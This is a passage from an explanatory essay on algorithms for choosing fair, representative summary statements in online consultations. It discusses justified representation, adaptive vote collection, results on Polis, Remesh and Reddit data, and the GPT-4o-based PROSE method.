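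Accurate estimates of each statement's support aren't enough to choose a fair summary. Suppose a summary has room for two statements. Half the town approves only statement X, and the other half approves both Y and Z. All three have 50 per cent support, but a summary without X would contain nothing that half the town approves. If each person votes on at most one of the three, we can't tell from the votes which statement is X, and choosing two at random will omit it one time in three.

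A platform that fixes its questions in advance therefore has to ask about many pairs of statements, and 197 statements make 19,306 pairs. For longer lists, the relevant pattern may appear only in larger combinations of statements. Halpern and colleagues prove that for some list lengths, the number of participants needed in the worst case grows at least as fast as the eleventh power of the number of statements. At that rate, doubling the statements would multiply the participants needed by 2,048.

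Their alternative is *adaptive*, meaning it uses earlier answers to decide what to ask next. It starts with a list of any *k* statements and shows them to new participants along with some other statements. It uses the answers to estimate how much each of the other statements would add to the proportional approval score. It adds the statement with the highest estimate to the list, removes the one whose loss would lower the score least, and repeats. When no remaining statement would add more than about 1/*k* points per person, the list satisfies extended justified representation.

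The number of participants this method needs grows slightly faster than the number of statements, but it rises with the sixth power of the length of the chosen list. The formula is no use for planning a consultation, because it gives a requirement of about 600 billion participants to choose ten statements from 197 with 95 per cent certainty when each participant answers 20. If the guarantee covers only groups at least twice the usual size, the number falls to about 350 million.

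In tests, far fewer participants were enough. Halpern and colleagues tested an adaptive version that reuses old votes and shows promising statements more often. They used 13 Polis datasets with 87 to 1,000 participants, each answering 20 statements, and chose lists of five, seven and ten statements. A list that scores 1 on their measure is guaranteed to satisfy extended justified representation, though a list with a lower score may also satisfy it. The adaptive method scored 1 in 83 per cent of cases and never scored below 0.75. Ranking by support scored below 1 in 38 per cent of cases, even with access to every vote.

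They also combined votes by 608 users of two Reddit forums, one for politics in general and one for conservatives. Each method chose ten of 2,135 comments. When they ranked comments by support, about a quarter of the users approved at most one of the ten, while 60 per cent approved seven or more. When they used proportional approval voting with all the votes, fewer than 10 per cent approved at most one. The adaptive method came close to that result with each user voting on 20 comments, less than 1 per cent of the total.

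Coverage needs less information. *Diverse Committees* proves that its adaptive method is 95 per cent certain to choose eight statements from 1,000 with at least a little over half of the best possible coverage. About 433,000 votes are enough, or 20 each from some 21,600 people. In tests on 18 Polis datasets, the methods designed for coverage reached about 80 per cent of participants when they had all the votes. That was about 6 per cent more people than ranking by support reached and 9 per cent more than proportional approval voting reached. With only 20 votes per person, the coverage methods kept 85 to 95 per cent of their score. If a tenth of those votes were also wrong, they kept 70 to 80 per cent.

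Both sets of tests share a weakness that matters for crosscutting minorities. The consultations had ended, so the researchers had to fill in missing votes instead of asking participants more questions. Halpern and colleagues did this with matrix factorisation, so a small minority that cut across its few factors could disappear from the data before the test began. They also removed statements that more than 60 per cent of people approved, because nearly universal approval makes the guarantees trivial to satisfy. A convener who left those statements in could satisfy the guarantees with a list that reveals little about what divides people.

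In a live conversation, an adaptive method would need at least some control over which statements participants see, which Polis now chooses for other purposes. Halpern and colleagues suggest letting each algorithm choose some of the statements. They also recommend a deadline for submitting statements, since the guarantee can't cover late ones that too few people have voted on.

### Combining representation with other goals

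Platforms often want comments that are popular, civil or acceptable across political lines. Revel and colleagues let the platform score comments however it prefers but require the selected comments to satisfy justified representation. Their method first adds comments until every large enough group has the minimum representation this requires, then fills the remaining places with the highest-scoring comments.

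They tested this on Remesh, a platform where people answer questions in their own words and vote on some of each other's answers. Two sessions about campus protests had about 300 participants each and ten questions in total. For each question, the method chose eight comments, so a group of about 38 people was large enough to claim one. The table shows the results for three scores.

| Score | Questions where the ordinary list already satisfied the guarantee | People with no approved comment, ordinary list | Same, with the guarantee | Ordinary score divided by new score |
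|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total approvals | 3 of 10 | 18% | 5% | 1.05 |
| Lowest approval among left, centre and right | 5 of 10 | 15% | 4% | 1.06 |
| Software's rating of the text for qualities such as compassion and reasoning | 10 of 10 | 4% | 2% | 1.18 |

The guarantee caused little loss, and the 1.18 figure overstates even this small loss. The ordinary list already satisfied the guarantee for every question, so a method that found the best permitted list would have lost nothing. The quicker method used in the test replaced some comments unnecessarily.

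The method in the second row has the same kind of goal as group-aware consensus. It required approval from the left, centre and right, but 15 per cent of people were still unrepresented, presumably because their views didn't fit the three groups well. Revel and colleagues added the guarantee without using anyone's political label, and representation improved in all three groups. Most of these votes were also predicted by Remesh, and no users saw the new lists.

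The guarantee could lower the score much more in other cases. With eight places, it can in the worst case reduce the total score for approval across political groups to an eighth of what it would otherwise be. If everyone belongs to one of three groups, and the members of each group all approve of at least one statement in common, the score without the guarantee is at most 8/(8 − 3), or 1.6, times the score with it.

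Meeting the guarantee required little sacrifice, partly because one or two comments were always enough to satisfy it, which left at least six places unrestricted. *Balanced justified representation* is stricter. It assigns each person to one statement on the list, with equal numbers for each statement. There must then be no group of *n*/*k* people who all approve the same statement but who each disapprove of the one they are assigned to.

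Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025), in *Generative Social Choice*, illustrate the difference with an example in which nine people hold one opinion and one person holds the opposite. A list with one statement for each opinion satisfies the simpler guarantee, but it gives both opinions equal space. Under the balanced guarantee, the majority gets nine tenths of the space.

Balance alone still doesn't guarantee the exemption for Dirk and Els. A list with the closure, the charges and the buses meets the balance requirement, because Els is the only resident who has to be assigned to a statement she doesn't approve. *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (Hafid, Berriche and Cointet, 2026) adds a rule against redundancy, which treats two statements as near-duplicates if almost the same people approve them. The same four residents approve the closure and the charges,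 so such a rule would drop one of those two statements and could make room for the exemption.

In tests on Remesh data, this combination gave the best compromise between proportional representation and diversity for lists of up to about five statements, though no method was best on every criterion. As written, Hafid and colleagues' definition of balance is stricter than Boehmer and colleagues'. It reserves a place for every statement that at least *n*/*k* people approve. In the small town, all four statements have at least two supporters, so no list of three could meet this definition.

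### Do people feel better represented?

A list can satisfy a mathematical guarantee without seeming fair to the people it describes. In the randomised trial that Gelauff cites, Venkat (2024, *The Efficacy of Different Analysis Algorithms for Summarizing Online Deliberations*) found that people consistently felt better represented by the summary inspired by social choice theory than by the Polis summary.

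The result is direct evidence that a summary can satisfy people without using opinion groups, although Venkat says the method needs more theoretical work before it suits real consultations. An average rating doesn't show whether ratings also improved among crosscutting minorities. People may also feel well represented by a list that leaves out one of their opinions if it includes others they care about more.

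Argument-based methods aim to describe each point of view with statements that don't contradict each other. In *Combining Voting and Abstract Argumentation to Understand Online Discussions*, Bernreiter, Maly and colleagues (2024) developed one such method and applied it to eight statements from a Polis conversation about electoral reform in Canada. They marked by hand which statements conflicted. The method then found eight points of view, each a set of statements that had no internal conflicts and could answer every objection from outside the set. A voting rule can pick a few of these points of view to represent as many participants as possible.

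Some participants didn't fit any of the eight. Seven people agreed with all three statements in favour of proportional representation, including one that it would reduce wild policy swings, and also agreed that first-past-the-post elections produce more stable government. No point of view that counted as consistent could include all four statements. Bernreiter and colleagues assume that people would reach a consistent position if they thought about the arguments for long enough. But a voter could reasonably believe that one system produces stable governments and the other produces stable policies, and whoever marks which statements conflict decides whether that belief is treated as a position or a mistake.

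### Writing statements that nobody submitted

A method that selects from existing statements can't include one that nobody wrote. *Generative social choice* uses a language model to write new ones. Boehmer and colleagues describe an early pilot with hundreds of participants, in which this approach produced five statements to represent Americans' views on personalised chatbots.

Boehmer and colleagues built a more flexible version called PROSE, which needs only some text from each participant and a word limit. The language model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, writes possible statements and predicts how much each participant would like them. PROSE first looks for statements that people would like very much. If a statement has enough supporters for its length, PROSE adds it to the list and removes that required number of supporters from the pool. When it finds no more such statements, it accepts a lower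 level of approval and tries again.

The word limit determines how many supporters a statement needs. In a test with comments from 41 people in the Bowling Green conversation, the limit was 164 words, or four per person, so a 20-word statement needed five supporters.

The method guarantees a form of balanced representation if the language model makes no mistakes, and a weaker form if it does. For example, if the model's statements attract only half as many supporters as the best possible ones, a group may need to be twice as large to be guaranteed representation.

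One alternative in the tests clustered participants by the similarity of their texts and produced a statement for each cluster. The table compares the two methods, with satisfaction on a scale from 1 to 6. The last two columns give the share of sampled statements that revealed a group with a valid complaint.

| Texts | Satisfaction, PROSE | Satisfaction, clusters | Complaints, PROSE | Complaints, clusters |
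|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birth control reviews, all ratings | 3.42 | 3.14 | 19% | 30% |
| Birth control reviews, extreme and middle ratings | 3.87 | 3.28 | 14% | 23% |
| Obesity drug reviews | 3.39 | 3.02 | 10% | 17% |
| Bowling Green | 3.54 | 2.79 | 5% | 37% |

PROSE did better on all four sets of texts, but no participant rated any of the statements. Instead, GPT-4o estimated people's satisfaction, using different instructions from those it followed inside PROSE. Its predictions for the same people under the two sets of instructions agreed only weakly, so at least one set of predictions must be a poor guide to what people want.

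PROSE also uses some clustering, because GPT-4o had trouble finding people who agreed with each other. The software first looks for similar texts, partly by clustering them, and then prompts GPT-4o to write a statement for the people who wrote them. It tries many candidate statements and keeps only those with enough predicted support, so a bad cluster does less damage than it would in Polis. But if Dirk and Els had written mostly about the car-free centre, the software might never have grouped them and prompted GPT-4o for a statement about the exemption.

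Grossi's objection that nobody can replicate a language model's computation applies to both uses of the model here. Grossi would generally prefer a simpler algorithm even if it performs worse, except for frequent, low-stakes decisions. A convener could answer part of the objection by asking participants to vote on the generated statements. Anyone could then check the list against real votes, although nobody could explain why the model wrote those statements and not others.

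### What a list leaves out

In the town of 120 people, a list could report that 70 want higher parking charges and 40 want the exemption, but it wouldn't show how many want both. The convener could publish that number too, though a list of ten statements has 45 pairs to report. A map gives a quicker impression of how opinions fit together, but showing them in two dimensions distorts them. The convener could publish a map alongside the list, as long as the map didn't determine what went on the list.

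Fair lists are also harder to explain than a list of the ten statements with the most support. Under proportional approval voting, a convener may have to tell 60 people that their seventh statement lost its place to one that only 40 people like. Finding the best list takes too long for large conversations, so practical methods approximate it and may return different lists from different starting points. The result is still easier to check than a Polis grouping, because anyone with the complete votes can test a finished list for justified representation, whatever method produced it.

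A representative list may also contradict itself. Justified representation counts approvals and ignores opposition, so a statement that 100 people like and 900 hate has the same claim to inclusion as one that 100 like and nobody opposes. Ignoring opposition is useful in a report on what people think, but less so in a set of rules. If Anthropic had used this standard to choose 95 statements based on the votes of the 1,094 people in its raw data, any 12 people who approved the same statement would have had a claim to representation. The list could have included both a rule to put the common good before individual liberty and a rule to do the reverse.

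Somebody also has to choose the length of the list, much as they would choose the number of clusters in k-means. With three places, a claim requires 40 people, which is exactly how many residents want the exemption. If the convener shortens the list to two, a claim requires 60 people, so those residents no longer have one.
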